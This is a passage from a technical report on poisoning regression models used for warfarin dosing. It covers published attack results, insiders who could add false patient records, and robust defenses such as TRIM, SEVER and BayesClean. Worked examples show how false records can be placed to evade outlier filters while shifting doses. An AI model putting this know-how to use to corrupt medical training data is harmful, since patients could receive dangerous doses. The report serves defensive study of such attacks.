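| LASSO | 8.49 | 11.20 | 22% |
| Elastic net | 8.52 | 11.07 | 21% |
| Huber regression | 8.40 | 8.46 | −1% |
| Kernel ridge | 8.41 | 10.98 | 21% |
| Neural network | 10.05 | 12.33 | 11% |
| Support vector regression | 10.85 | 12.52 | 14% |

The median error rose from 8.49 mg for the seven clean models to 11.07 mg for the poisoned ones, an increase of about 30%. Each error is one model's mean absolute error, so these medians are taken across models, not patients. A dose is acceptable if it is within 20% of the patient's true dose, which means between 24 and 36 mg for someone who needs 30 mg. Of every 100 patients who would have received an acceptable dose from the clean model, about 79 would still have received one from a typical poisoned model.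 Huber regression, which gives less weight to large residuals, was almost unaffected.

The direction of these errors probably matters more than their average size. Flip moves extreme responses to the opposite limit, and most warfarin doses lie near the bottom of the range because a few patients need far more than the rest. The attack would therefore mostly copy the records of patients with the lowest doses and change their doses to the highest. By the consortium's formula, patients with low doses tend to be old and small, or to carry gene variants that make them sensitive to warfarin. Training on these records would raise the predicted dose for the people most likely to bleed. This is an inference from how the attack works, since Müller and colleagues do not report errors by direction or by patient group.

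The 1.7% figure also depends on what counts as a contributor. The consortium's 22 research groups supplied an average of about 4.5% of the data each, so someone who controlled one group's database could corrupt more than twice as much as someone who controlled one person's submissions. Actual shares vary, and a large hospital's data manager would have more influence than these averages indicate.

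### Why the two results differ

The gap between a median dose change of 139% and a 30% increase in error comes partly from what the researchers measured, so it doesn't by itself show that one attack was much stronger. Jagielski and colleagues report how far poisoning moved the predictions, while Müller and colleagues report how far the predictions were from the true doses, and the clean models were already off by 8.5 mg on average. Moving a prediction doesn't always increase its error by the same amount, because the change sometimes cancels part of the existing error.

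If the model's original errors and the changes caused by poisoning are unrelated and roughly normally distributed, poisoning must move predictions by about 9 mg in root mean square to raise the mean absolute error from 8.49 to 11.07 mg. Half the predictions would move by more than about 6 mg, which is 20% of a 30 mg dose.

The studies also differ greatly in the number of false records. The median change was 75% at a poisoning rate of 8%. At two false records per 100 clean ones, it would be 17% if the change is proportional to the ratio of false to clean records, and 36% if it is proportional to the square root of that ratio. The 20% implied by the later study lies within that range. This comparison is rough because the studies used different attacks and different patients, but it suggests that the poisoning rate and the choice of measure can account for most of the gap.

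The small training set probably does not explain the larger result. Jagielski and colleagues had about 2.8 training records per feature, and Müller and colleagues had about 19. Having fewer records raises the average leverage, but at a fixed poisoning rate it also means fewer false records, and the two effects cancel. For identical false records with average leverage, p h₀ equals the number of coefficients times p/n, whatever the size of the dataset. The number of coefficients was almost the same in both studies.

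A shortage of records can still increase the damage to new patients, as may have happened with new houses in the house-price experiments. But the warfarin data shows no sign of this effect, because the strongest attacks on both ridge and LASSO measured damage on the training records rather than on validation records. Repeating the 20% attack on all the available patients would test for the effect directly. Without that test, the ratio of features to records may have contributed to the size of the dose changes, but the evidence can be explained without it.

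Both results depend on a wide range of permitted doses. Under OLS, a typical added error of 9 mg with two false records per 100 requires false doses at least 127 mg a week away from the clean predictions, since the ceiling R√(p/n)/2 must be at least 9. This limit applies to the training patients and is only approximate for new ones. Both studies scaled doses by the range found in the data, so a few patients with exceptional needs widen the permitted range for everyone. Johnson and colleagues mention a patient who needed 20 mg a day, or 140 mg a week, more than four times the median dose. If a database flagged any dose above 80 mg a week, an attacker would have to use much smaller residuals, but the check would also flag genuine patients with high needs.

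### How false patient records could enter the data

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes insiders with routine access as the most realistic attackers, including radiology technicians, pathology staff, employees who document patient visits, data analysts and research coordinators. None of them needs access to the model's code or the computers that train it. A research coordinator who submits a site's records to a dosing dataset, or an analyst who merges files from several sites, would be well placed to add false patients.

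Outsiders could also create false records by posing as patients. In one of the review's scenarios, a coordinated group visits clinics and gives scripted medical histories, which note-taking software then writes into the health record. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that this would cost $50,000 to $200,000, and they have low confidence in the scenario. It would work poorly for warfarin because a convincing record needs a genotype, a series of blood tests and a stable dose, all of which an insider could type in.

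The review combines findings from 41 security studies, mostly on language models, image classifiers and systems that learn by trial and error. Its central claim is that 100 to 500 false samples are enough to poison a model, regardless of dataset size. Neither this claim nor the similar finding for language models applies to a dosing regression with limited values. The review's estimate that attacks typically go undetected for 6 to 12 months is a projection, not a measurement. Its analysis of routes of entry into hospitals applies better, because these are much the same for any kind of model.

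Abtahi and colleagues describe their eight scenarios as "threat modeling projections, not documented incidents". Müller and colleagues write that poisoning has already happened in real life, but the two papers they cite are about malware detection and attacks on neural networks. None of these works documents a deliberate poisoning of a regression used to treat patients. The documented errors in patient data are accidental. The mix-ups between pounds and kilograms reported in Pennsylvania changed individual doses directly, not through a fitted model.

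A larger accident could change a model. Suppose one of the 22 research groups, of average size, had recorded all its patients' weights in pounds. If patients' weights average 80 kg with a standard deviation of 20 kg and are unrelated to the other features, the weight coefficient in the consortium's formula would fall by about half, from 0.0128 to 0.0062. This would badly mislead a researcher who wanted to know how weight affects warfarin dose. The predicted doses would change much less, and few patients would notice any difference. For a 60-year-old who is 170 cm tall and needs no adjustments, the dose at 50 kg would rise from 37.9 to 40.0 mg a week, and the dose at 110 kg would fall from 47.9 to 44.9 mg.

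### From a wrong prediction to a harmed patient

Both poisoning studies are simulations that end with a predicted dose. They leave out blood tests, dose adjustments and a doctor's judgment, so their figures cannot predict how many bleeds or clots would result. Whether a wrong prediction harms anyone depends on how the formula came into use, how wrong the first dose is and how quickly someone corrects it.

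An attacker must corrupt the training data before the model is fitted. The consortium published its formula in 2009, and Johnson and colleagues reprinted it with fixed coefficients in 2016. CPIC lists no changes to its dosing recommendations since that year's update. Corrupting a hospital's records today would not change the formula. The risk is to new formulas and to systems that refit their models as patient data arrive. Researchers are still developing formulas and software for warfarin, including *AI-WAR*, a management program built around a neural network.

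A new formula normally also has to pass a test on other patients. *Warfarin dosing strategies evolution and its progress* describes the usual procedure: researchers fit a linear regression to one group of patients, then compare its predictions with the actual doses of a smaller, similar group. A mean error of 11 mg would look suspicious to anyone who knew that comparable formulas have a mean error of 8.5 mg. The test is weaker if the second group comes from the same corrupted database. It can also miss an attack on a small genetic group, like the one in the gene-carrier example.

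The harm from a poisoned formula also depends on what doctors would do without it. They often start every patient on a dose close to the population average, such as 4 to 5 mg a day. If doses are evenly spread between the quantiles that Jagielski and colleagues report, giving everyone 30 mg a week would miss the right dose by at least 10 or 11 mg a week on average. The poisoned models of Müller and colleagues missed it by about 11 mg. On average, their attack therefore removed most or all of the advantage of using a model, but did not make dosing much worse than a standard starting dose. The 20% attack of Jagielski and colleagues changed doses so much that many patients would be far worse off than on a standard dose if nobody intervened.

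Monitoring can take weeks to make up for a poor starting dose. *Pharmacogenomics-guided cardiovascular therapy in low- and middle-income countries* reports on an Indian randomized trial in which patients whose doctors used genetic information reached the target INR after a median of 18 days, compared with 34 days under standard care. Over three months, the first group spent a median of 43% of the time in the target range, compared with 9% for the second. This is a single trial, and its standard-care patients were in range unusually rarely, so it is a weak basis for a general estimate.

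Monitoring should catch most large errors sooner. The manufacturer Taro's prescribing information (2022) tells doctors to adjust the dose according to the INR and to test daily at first, until the result is stable in the target range. PharmGKB's *Annotation of CPNDS Guideline for warfarin and CYP2C9, VKORC1* summarizes Canadian advice to use dosing formulas, but not as a replacement for regular INR tests. *Toward Personalized Anticoagulation* describes a Qatari heart hospital where doctors changed the dose daily in response to the INR after valve surgery. With daily adjustments, a wrong prediction affects only the first few doses. But a patient who starts treatment at home and has weekly tests could take a wrong dose for seven days.

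Large errors are also easier to notice before the patient takes the first tablet. If poisoning raises a 30 mg weekly dose by 139%, the model recommends about 10 mg a day, twice the usual starting dose, and a doctor or pharmacist might well question it. An increase of 20% gives about 5 mg a day, which looks ordinary. The smaller error is also less dangerous for most patients, but a patient with both sensitive genotypes in the dosing table needs only 0.9 mg a day, so 5 mg would be more than five times the right dose. A doctor who trusts the formula because it accounts for genes may be less cautious than one who knows that the starting dose is a guess.

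Some dosing schemes enlarge an error before any test can reveal it. Johnson and colleagues reproduce a method from the European EU-PACT trial that uses the consortium's predicted maintenance dose to calculate higher doses for the first three days. The first day's dose is 1.5 times the maintenance dose for a patient with two normal copies of CYP2C9, and 3.1 times for a patient with two copies of variant 3. The second patient breaks the drug down slowly, so it takes much longer to reach a steady level. If a poisoned model overestimates the maintenance dose by 2 mg a day, the first patient would receive 3 mg too much on the first day and the second would receive over 6 mg too much. The US label text reproduced in NDClist's *FDA Label for Warfarin Sodium* advises against routine loading doses, which may increase bleeding.

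## Removing suspicious records and fitting robustly

An analyst who suspects false patient records can fit the model, delete the records with the largest residuals and fit again. This usually works for one false record but often fails for a group, because the group pulls the line toward itself and so shrinks its own residuals, an effect called masking. Other methods limit each record's influence on the fit, search for a clean subset or look for many records that shift the fit in the same direction. Each relies on an assumption that an attacker may be able to violate.

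### How false records hide one another

After fitting, each of p identical false records has the residual r₀/(1 + p h₀), which shrinks as p grows. The table shows this effect in the evenly spread example, again assuming the clean records scatter around their line with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| False records at (1, 0) | Slope | Residual of each | Studentized residual | Cook's distance of each |
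|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | −0.77 | −6.2 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.40 | −0.67 | −3.6 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.26 | −0.57 | −2.6 | 0.10 |
| 25 | 0.00 | −0.40 | −1.5 | 0.02 |

Under Cook's guideline, removing a record should leave the estimate within the 10% confidence region, which here means a distance below about 0.11. A single false record exceeds this limit, but ten false records each stay below it, even though together they cut the slope by more than half.

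*Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression* (2010) gives two reasons why checks that delete one record at a time fail. After an outlier is deleted, the remaining outliers keep the prediction close to its value, and they inflate the estimate of ordinary scatter. With 25 false records, that estimate is 0.27 instead of 0.1, so a residual of −0.40 looks normal.

Genuine records can also look false, which statisticians call swamping. With 40 false records at (1, 0), each false record has a residual of −0.31, and 25 of the 100 genuine records have residuals larger in absolute value. An analyst who deleted the worst-fitting records would start with genuine ones and make the fit worse.

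Some checks look for groups of outliers. *Robust Estimation in High Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017) builds on a method by Peña and Yohai, who measured how deleting each record changes every prediction so that similar outliers show up together. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) describes a two-step procedure that Atkinson proposed in 1986. He first fitted subsamples with Rousseeuw's least median of squares to identify possible outliers, then checked them one at a time. Simulations in *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (2026) also support starting with a robust fit. Its residuals exposed the outliers, while the classical fit missed some outliers (masking) and made good records look like outliers (swamping).

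### Huber regression

In OLS, each record pulls on the coefficients in proportion to its features times its residual, and the fitted coefficients are those at which the pulls sum to zero. Huber regression limits how much the residual can add to this pull. Its loss is quadratic for small residuals and linear beyond a threshold δ, so a record with a residual of 10δ pulls no harder than one with the same features and a residual of δ.

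A common choice of δ is 1.35 times the ordinary scatter, or 0.135 for a scatter of 0.1. With this δ and clean records that lie exactly on their line, five false records at (1, 0) lower the slope from 0.60 to 0.56 under Huber regression and to 0.40 under OLS. With 25 false records, the Huber slope is 0.40 and the OLS slope is zero.

Huber regression is designed for false records that have large residuals and ordinary features. It limits the effect of a record's residual but not of its features, so a record with extreme enough features can still control the fit. A false record at (10, 0) lowers the Huber slope to 0.45, and one at (30, 0) lowers it to about −0.01. The second record is 29.5 from the mean of x, while the distances of all 100 clean records add up to 25, so the clean records cannot balance its pull until the line passes close to it.

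This explains an apparent conflict between two studies. Jagielski and colleagues found that Huber regression could be worse than no defense. On house prices, it raised the poisoned ridge model's MSE to 3.28 times the undefended level. By contrast, Müller and colleagues found that adding 2% false records to the warfarin data barely affected Huber regression.

The Flip attack on the warfarin data keeps the features of real patients, so it produces large residuals at ordinary feature values, which Huber regression handles well. The house-price attack can choose features that give its records high leverage, which is easier because the model has few training records per feature. The fit then passes close to the false records. Because their residuals are small, they keep their full influence, while Huber regression limits the influence of genuine records that fit badly. The poisoning rates also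 differed, with up to 20% of the training set poisoned in the house-price tests. The warfarin result is good evidence of protection against false doses attached to ordinary patients, but not against false patients with unusual combinations of features.

### Random samples and tests of single records

RANSAC (random sample consensus) fits a model to a small random sample and counts how many other records lie far from it. If too many do, it discards the model and draws another sample. The method assumes that at least one sample will contain only genuine records. At a poisoning rate of 20%, a sample of two records, enough for a straight line, contains only genuine records 64% of the time. A model with 167 features and an intercept needs at least 168 records, and the chance that all of them are genuine is 0.8¹⁶⁸, or about one in 19 quadrillion. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the chance is about one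 in 30.

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Sever* that the share of outliers RANSAC can tolerate shrinks in proportion to 1/d, where d is the number of features. In the house-price test of Jagielski and colleagues, RANSAC reduced the damage to ridge regression but still left an MSE 4.66 times that of the clean model. They had tuned its sample size and given it the number of false records, which a real defender would rarely know.

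Rejection on negative impact (RONI) trains a model with and without a record and rejects the record if including it makes predictions on a validation sample much worse. It was designed for spam filters, where a single email containing a whole dictionary can do measurable harm. In regression, one record among hundreds may change the error by less than the noise in the validation sample. For example, adding one false record at (1, 0) to the 100 clean ones raises the clean MSE by 0.00024. With a scatter of 0.1 and 50 clean validation records, chance typically changes the comparison by about 0.0004.

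The test also needs clean validation records. If the validation sample has the same mix of genuine and false records as the training data, the poisoned OLS fit already has the lowest MSE on that mix, so removing any record, even a false one, appears to make the model worse. In the 2018 tests, RONI increased the MSE of the poisoned ridge model by 18%, using a validation sample of 50 records that could contain false ones.

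### Trimming and the TRIM loop

Least trimmed squares (LTS), which Rousseeuw introduced in 1984, ignores the worst-fitting records. It chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of the h smallest squared residuals, where h is the number of records it keeps. In a program distributed by PhysioNet, h must be at least half the dataset and defaults to about three quarters. The method assumes that the genuine records outnumber the false ones and fit a common line better than any mixture of the two does.

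Least trimmed squares has a high breakdown point, but it drops the same number of records from a clean dataset as from a poisoned one. *A Fast Algorithm for Robust Regression with Penalised Trimmed Squares* (2009) notes that this makes its estimates less precise, and that computing them exactly takes exponential time. There are about 10²⁶ ways to choose which 100 of 125 records to keep.

TRIM, the defense that Jagielski and colleagues proposed in 2018, applies trimming to OLS and its penalized variants. The defender must supply p, the number of poisoned records, so that the algorithm can keep the other n. It then works as follows:

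1. Choose n of the n + p records at random and fit the model to them.
2. Use that model to calculate the residuals of all n + p records.
3. Keep the n records with the smallest residuals.
4. Refit the model to those records.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the loss stops falling.

In the evenly spread example with five false records at (1, 0), a typical random start gives a slope of about 0.4. The false records then have residuals of −0.67, while no genuine record has a residual above about 0.13 in magnitude. TRIM drops all five false records, and the next fit recovers the slope of 0.6.

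The loop always ends, because neither reselecting nor refitting can raise the loss and there are finitely many subsets. But it can end with a bad fit. With 40 false records added to the same 100 clean ones, a poisoning rate of 29%, a typical starting fit is already skewed toward the false records.

| Fit | Slope | Genuine records dropped next | False records dropped next |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.14 | 25 | 15 |
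| Second | −0.26 | 40 | 0 |
| Third | −0.39 | 40 | 0 |

After the third fit the selection no longer changes, so TRIM returns a slope of −0.39. It has dropped every genuine record with x above 0.6 and kept all 40 false ones. This is only a local optimum, because its loss is 0.020 and dropping the false records instead would give a loss of zero.

Software for LTS reduces this risk by trying many starting points. *A Fast Algorithm for S-Regression Estimates* describes how Rousseeuw and Van Driessen applied a "concentration step" to many candidates obtained by subsampling. This step plays the same role as TRIM's reselecting and refitting. *RobPy* (2024), a Python package, keeps the result with the lowest loss and usually refits with new weights to recover some precision. In the example with 40 false records, two records drawn at random have a 51% chance of both being genuine, which gives the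 correct line immediately. With hundreds of features, the chance of drawing only genuine records is as small as it is for RANSAC.

In the 2018 tests, TRIM's MSE was at most 1% higher than the clean model's for both ridge and LASSO on all three datasets. For LASSO on house prices it was 6.4% lower, perhaps because trimming also removed some unusual genuine houses. TRIM was also the fastest defense, at about 0.02 seconds per run. These results showed that trimming was a strong defense against the attacks of the time, but they depended on TRIM being given the exact number of false records.

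### What TRIM guarantees

Jagielski and colleagues also proved a limit on the error that holds for any false records. Let a = p/n be the number of false records per clean one, and suppose TRIM finds the global optimum, the subset and coefficients with the lowest loss of all. Then there are at least (1 − a)n clean records on which

MSE ≤ (1 + a/(1 − a)) × clean loss

where the clean loss is that of the model fitted to the clean data alone, including any penalty. At a = 0.2, the factor is 1.25.

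In the proof, the n clean records are one of the subsets TRIM could have chosen, so the loss on the subset it chooses cannot be higher than the clean loss. That subset contains at most a·n false records, so at least (1 − a)n are clean. Even if those clean records account for all the squared error in the subset, averaging it over (1 − a)n records instead of n raises the mean by a factor of at most 1/(1 − a), which equals 1 + a/(1 − a).

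The bound uses the ratio a, not the poisoning rate. The highest poisoning rate in the experiments, 20% of the training set, gives a = 0.25 and a factor of 1.33.

The guarantee does not cover a run that stops at a local optimum. In the example with 40 false records, the clean loss is zero, so the global optimum must fit at least 60 clean records perfectly. TRIM's line has a typical error of 0.18 even on the 60 clean records it kept, so it is not the global optimum.

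The bound also leaves out a share of the clean records, up to a, and an attacker can influence which ones. With 1,000 genuine patients and 20 false ones, it covers only 980 of the genuine patients. The other 20 could be all the carriers of a particular gene variant, and the bound places no limit on the errors in their doses.

### Trimming the gene carriers

The gene-carrier example shows when this happens. Of 1,000 genuine patients, the 20 carriers need 20 mg a week and the rest need 35 mg. An attacker adds false carriers with a dose of 65 mg, and TRIM is given the number added. The table leaves out ordinary scatter in the doses and assumes a typical random start.

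| False carriers | Carrier dose before trimming (mg) | Distance of genuine carriers from it (mg) | Distance of false carriers from it (mg) | Carrier dose after trimming (mg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35 | 15 | 30 | 20 |
| 20 | 42.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 20 or 65 |
| 30 | 47 | 27 | 18 | 65 |

With ten false carriers, the genuine carriers are the majority, so the fitted dose lies closer to them. TRIM removes the false records and restores the correct dose. With 20 genuine and 20 false carriers, both groups lie 22.5 mg from the fitted dose, so TRIM cannot distinguish them by their residuals. A small imbalance in the random starting subset can then determine which group it keeps. If it keeps the false group, the model predicts 65 mg for carriers, which is worse than the 42.5 mg it predicted without any defense.

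With 30 false carriers, trimming removes the genuine ones. A better search would not help, because removing the 20 genuine carriers and any ten false ones gives a loss of zero, just as removing all 30 false carriers does. Both answers are global optima and satisfy TRIM's guarantee, so choosing between them takes outside knowledge.

Real doses also scatter around the model's predictions, which weakens trimming even where it should work. If ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 12 mg, some of the 980 other patients will have larger residuals than the false carriers. With ten false carriers, only about four of the first ten records removed would be false. Later rounds would remove more false records as the fitted dose moved back toward 20 mg, but probably not all of them. A defender could check for this problem by seeing whether the removed records came mostly from one group of patients.

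### When nobody knows the poisoning rate

Trimming leaves some false records in the data if the defender underestimates how many there are. If the defender's guess is too high, it also removes genuine records, often the unusual ones that carry information about rare patients. Müller and colleagues poisoned the warfarin, loan and house-price datasets with false records numbering 4% of the clean ones, then ran TRIM with guesses from 0% to 10%. The error on separate test records was lowest when the guess was correct and rose when it was too low or too high.

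The iTrim defense estimates the share of false records from the training loss. It runs TRIM with increasing guesses of that share and stops when the loss falls by less than a threshold from one guess to the next. It assumes that removing false records lowers the loss sharply, while removing genuine ones lowers it only a little. In the evenly spread example with five false records, the training loss is 0.025 with none removed, and falls to 0.021, 0.017, 0.012, 0.006 and 0 as the five are removed one by one. Removing genuine records after that cannot improve the fit.

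The method relies on false records fitting much worse than genuine ones, which makes this bend in the curve visible. Müller and colleagues used a threshold of 0.001 on responses scaled from 0 to 1 and found that values between 0.0001 and 0.05 worked about equally well on their 26 datasets. If the false records have residuals similar to those of genuine records, the loss falls smoothly and iTrim has no clear stopping point.

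On the warfarin data, iTrim nearly eliminated the average damage from 2% false records without knowing the rate.

| Model | Clean error (mg/week) | Poisoned error (mg/week) | Error with iTrim (mg/week) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 8.49 | 10.99 | 8.51 |
| LASSO | 8.49 | 11.20 | 8.49 |
| Huber regression | 8.40 | 8.46 | 8.41 |
| Neural network | 10.05 | 12.33 | 9.86 |
| Support vector regression | 10.85 | 12.52 | 11.19 |

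Across all seven models, the median loss of acceptable doses fell from 21% to zero. These averages do not show whether iTrim also removed genuine patients with rare genotypes, whose errors would barely affect a mean over thousands of people. The attack was also easy to detect from its residuals, since Flip gives its records the most extreme doses allowed.

Proda, the defense in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, replaces TRIM's single random start with many small ones. It draws β groups of γ records, fits a model to each group and finds the n records closest to each model. It then refits to those n records and keeps the set with the lowest MSE. To make the chance of drawing no clean group less than 1 in 100,000, it needs

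β = ln(0.00001) / ln(1 − (1 − ε)^γ)

groups, where ε is the poisoning rate. Each group must contain at least d + 1 records for d features. At a rate of 20%, groups of six require 38 draws, and groups of 50 require about 807,000.

The paper presents Proda as faster than TRIM in the worst case, since TRIM could go through an exponential number of subsets. In practice, TRIM took about 0.02 seconds, while Proda with groups of 50 needed more than 13 minutes by the paper's estimate. The number of groups Proda needs also grows exponentially with the number of features. With 167 features, it would need about 2 × 10¹⁷ groups, which would take seven million years at the same speed. The tests of the defense used only three to eight features from each dataset.

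The paper recommends assuming a poisoning rate of 20% when the true rate is unknown, and its results seem to show that overestimating is harmless. For LASSO on house prices, the clean MSE was 0.03. At a true rate of 20%, Proda's MSE was 0.075 if the defender assumed 10% and 0.005 if the defender assumed 20%. At a true rate of 4%, assuming 20% gave an MSE of 0.002.

These figures do not contradict Müller's finding that overestimating the rate does harm, because the Proda paper measured the MSE on the records that the defense kept. Discarding badly fitting records lowers that MSE whether they are false or genuine. Müller and colleagues measured the error on separate test records, the error that matters for future patients, so their result is the better guide to the harm from overestimating.

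### Filtering by direction

The 2018 paper *Sever* describes a method that examines each record's pull on the coefficients, not just its residual. This pull is the record's gradient, which for least squares is its features multiplied by its residual. False records that do serious harm must have large gradients that point in roughly the same direction. The method fits the model, calculates every gradient and finds the direction in which the gradients vary most. It then scores each record by the square of its gradient along that direction, removes records with the highest scores and refits.

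A false record at (10, 0) shows why this can help. After an OLS fit to all 101 records, its residual has a magnitude of 0.52, less than twice the largest genuine residual of 0.30. But it pulls on the slope 33 times as strongly as the genuine record with the largest residual, because it lies so far from the mean of x.

However, when a false record's leverage is close to 1, its gradient may not stand out, just as its residual doesn't. In the five-patient dosing table with one weight recorded as 198 kg, the false record's residual is only −1.7 mg. Its weight is 106 kg from the mean, and multiplying the two gives a pull of −180 on the slope. The genuine patient who weighs 50 kg has a larger pull, +200, so SEVER would remove that patient first.

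The 2018 paper proves an error bound for SEVER that does not grow with the number of features, d. The main assumption is that the gradients of genuine records do not vary too much in any direction. For least squares, under further conditions on the features and noise, the error in the coefficients is on the order of √ε, where ε is the corrupted share. The best possible rate for normally distributed features is proportional to ε. At 2% corruption, √ε is 0.14 and ε is 0.02. The proof also needs on the order of d⁵/ε² records. For 167 features and 2% corruption, that is about 3 × 10¹⁴, so the theorem offers no practical assurance for a warfarin dataset.

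The experiments are more encouraging. Diakonikolas and colleagues trained ridge regression on 3,084 records from a drug-discovery dataset with 410 features. They designed false records to cancel the effect of the genuine ones, so that a model with all its coefficients at zero fitted the poisoned data best. These false records had residuals and feature values within the normal range. With one false record for every ten clean ones, SEVER had a test MSE of 1.42, compared with 1.23 for a model trained on clean data alone and 1.51 to 2.33 for the other defenses. Most of the other defenses did worse than removing nothing, because they removed mainly genuine records.

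Masking can still affect SEVER. In the same paper's tests on a spam classifier, six of 48 attacks caused large errors after two rounds of filtering, because some false records looked harmless until SEVER had removed others. With a third round, the error rate in all six cases was at most 7.4%. The practical version of SEVER also needs an estimate of the poisoning rate. In the regression tests, it removed half the assumed number of false records in each of four rounds, so it removed twice the assumed number in total.

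SEVER also cannot tell the genuine carriers from the false ones in the gene-carrier example with 20 of each. The two groups have the same features and residuals of equal size and opposite sign, so their squared scores are identical. More generally, a small group of genuine patients who respond differently to a drug can pull the fit in a shared direction, as an attack does.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues retested TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER in 2026 on four datasets. Even against an attack that wasn't designed to avoid detection, some of the defenses reduced the error only when less than about 15% of the training set was poisoned, and increased it at higher rates. Huber regression did poorly on three of the four datasets. Trimming can increase the error by settling on a local optimum, as in the example with 40 false records, where TRIM discarded 40 genuine records and kept every false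 one. When the attack was designed more to avoid detection than to cause damage, most of the defenses left a larger error than no defense.

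## False records that look like genuine ones

Residual and gradient filters flag records that stand out. An attacker can therefore add only records that a genuine patient might have produced. Each one does less harm than a record at the edge of the permitted range, so the total damage depends on how many the attacker can add and how ordinary they have to look.

### Five records within the normal range

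Suppose 100 clean records scatter around the line y = 0.2 + 0.6x, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the responses. The feature x has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. An attacker adds five records at x = 0.7 with a response of 0.42, which is 0.2 below the line. Each has leverage 0.05, so p h₀ is 0.25. The shift formula then gives a slope change of 5 × 0.2 × (−0.2)/1.25 = −0.16, which lowers the slope from 0.60 to 0.44.

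The false records do not stand out in either column. Their x is two standard deviations above the mean, and their response is less than one standard deviation below the average response. After fitting, each has a residual of −0.16, and about 11 genuine records have larger residuals. Each has a Cook's distance of 0.05, less than half of Cook's suggested limit. The usual leverage threshold would only just flag them, along with six or seven genuine records.

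The five records are easier to spot as a group. If x and the noise are normally distributed, a genuine record has only about a 1 in 1,900 chance of being that high in x and that far below the line. An analyst who plotted the data might notice five such records in one corner, but an attacker can spread them out.

The shift is also hard to distinguish from chance in a small dataset. With 100 records, the slope has a standard error of 0.10, so a change of 0.16 would surprise few analysts. With 10,000 clean records and 500 false ones, the change is still 0.16, but the standard error is only 0.01.

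False records closer to the center of the data are harder to notice, but each one has less effect. The table shows how many the attacker needs to lower the slope by at least 0.16 if each one lies the same number of standard deviations above the mean of x as it does below the line.

| Distance in each direction (standard deviations) | False records needed | Poisoning rate | Residual after fitting (standard deviations) |
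|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1.0% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.9% | 2.3 |
| 2 | 5 | 4.8% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 24 | 19% | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 320 | 76% | 0.1 |

False records placed half as far from the mean of x also have half the residual, so each has about a quarter of the effect. At half a standard deviation, they would have to outnumber the genuine records three to one.

Trimming increases the error in this example. If TRIM is given the correct number of false records, five, it removes the five records with the largest residuals, which are all likely to be genuine. Many of these lie on the side that the false records pulled the line away from, so removing them gives the false records more influence on the fit. For normally distributed noise, the slope settles at about 0.39 on average, compared with 0.44 without any defense.

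### Weighing damage against detection

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues built this trade-off into the attack. The attacker still solves the two-level problem of choosing records that harm the refitted model, but now maximizes

α × damage − (1 − α) × detection risk

Damage is the MSE on clean validation records. The weight α runs from 0 to 1, and at 1 the attacker ignores detection. The two terms can differ greatly in size, so the researchers rescale both to keep one from dominating the other.

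One measure of detection risk uses two lines parallel to the clean fit, one residual standard deviation (σ) above and below it. The risk is the product of the false records' losses relative to these two lines. For a single record with residual r from the clean fit, it is proportional to (r² − σ²)². This is zero when the record lies exactly one standard deviation from the clean line and rises steeply beyond that. A record three standard deviations away has about seven times the risk of a record two away. A cautious attacker therefore places records about one standard deviation from the line, where they still shift the fit but have ordinary residuals.

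This measure ignores how unusual the features are, so a record can have a low risk score even if no genuine record has the same combination of feature values. The researchers chose it because existing defenses reject records with large losses or gradients, so their results show how well false records can get past those defenses. Checking the features might catch some of these records.

The attacker in these experiments knows the training data and the model but not the defense. The researchers tested linear models on four datasets and averaged the results over ten random splits of each.

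| Dataset | Predicted quantity | Training records | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | Interest rate | 3,361 | 88 |
| Heart Disease | Heart disease | 1,599 | 28 |
| Boston Housing | House price | 253 | 13 |
| Appliances | Energy use | 9,868 | 16 |

They report each defense's "defense gain", the percentage by which it lowers the test error of the poisoned model. A defense that lowers the error from 0.50 to 0.40 has a gain of 20%, and one that raises it from 0.50 to 0.60 has a gain of −20%.

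### When a defense is worse than none

At α = 0.1, a setting that strongly favors stealth, most of the gains for TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER were negative. Some were negative even at α = 1 when the poisoning rate was high. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suspect swamping at high rates, where genuine records can have larger errors than false ones. In a small simulation with one feature, TRIM began to miss false records at a poisoning rate of about 24%, even though it was given the number of false records.

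The gain can be negative even when the attack did little damage. In the experiments, the error without a defense fell as the attacker put more weight on stealth. When there is less damage to undo, the harm from discarding genuine records more easily exceeds the benefit.

The experiments also made some defenses discard many genuine records. Because the experiments covered poisoning rates up to 45%, the researchers set the defenses that need a rejection rate to discard 40% of the records, whatever the true poisoning rate. In the example with five false records, this would remove 42 of the 105 records, including all five false ones and 37 genuine ones. The standard error of the slope would rise from 0.10 to about 0.26, and the defense gain would be roughly −8%. Even a perfect filter could gain only 3%, because the attack barely affects the average error. Some of the negative gains may therefore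 reflect the rejection rate as well as the attack.

The results are also a poor guide to what happens at 2%. The researchers added false records in batches of 7.5% of the training set, so they tested nothing between zero and 7.5%, and their main conclusions concern rates above 20%. They justify these high rates partly by the shared weaknesses of identical sensors. They also argue that a defender who notices an attack may throw away the whole training set, so an attacker has reason to make many small changes instead of a few large ones. Adding many false records is harder in a medical registry, where every false patient needs a plausible history.

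### BayesClean

BayesClean, the defense that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose, does not need to know the poisoning rate. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives a range of plausible coefficients instead of a single set. For a record with features x, the variance of the prediction is

noise variance + xᵀΣx

where Σ describes the remaining uncertainty about the coefficients. More data shrinks the second term. BayesClean estimates the noise variance from the training records, so false records that disagree with the rest increase it and widen the interval around each prediction.

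The method accepts records whose response is close to the prediction, flags those somewhat farther away for inspection and rejects the rest. In the experiments, the limits were 0.5 and 1.5 predictive standard deviations, and the researchers rejected the flagged records too. (This description follows the paper's text. The printed condition compares the absolute values of the response and the limit, which does not exactly define an interval around the prediction.) If residuals are normally distributed, only 38% of genuine records lie within half a standard deviation of the prediction, so rejecting everything outside that range discards most of a clean dataset.

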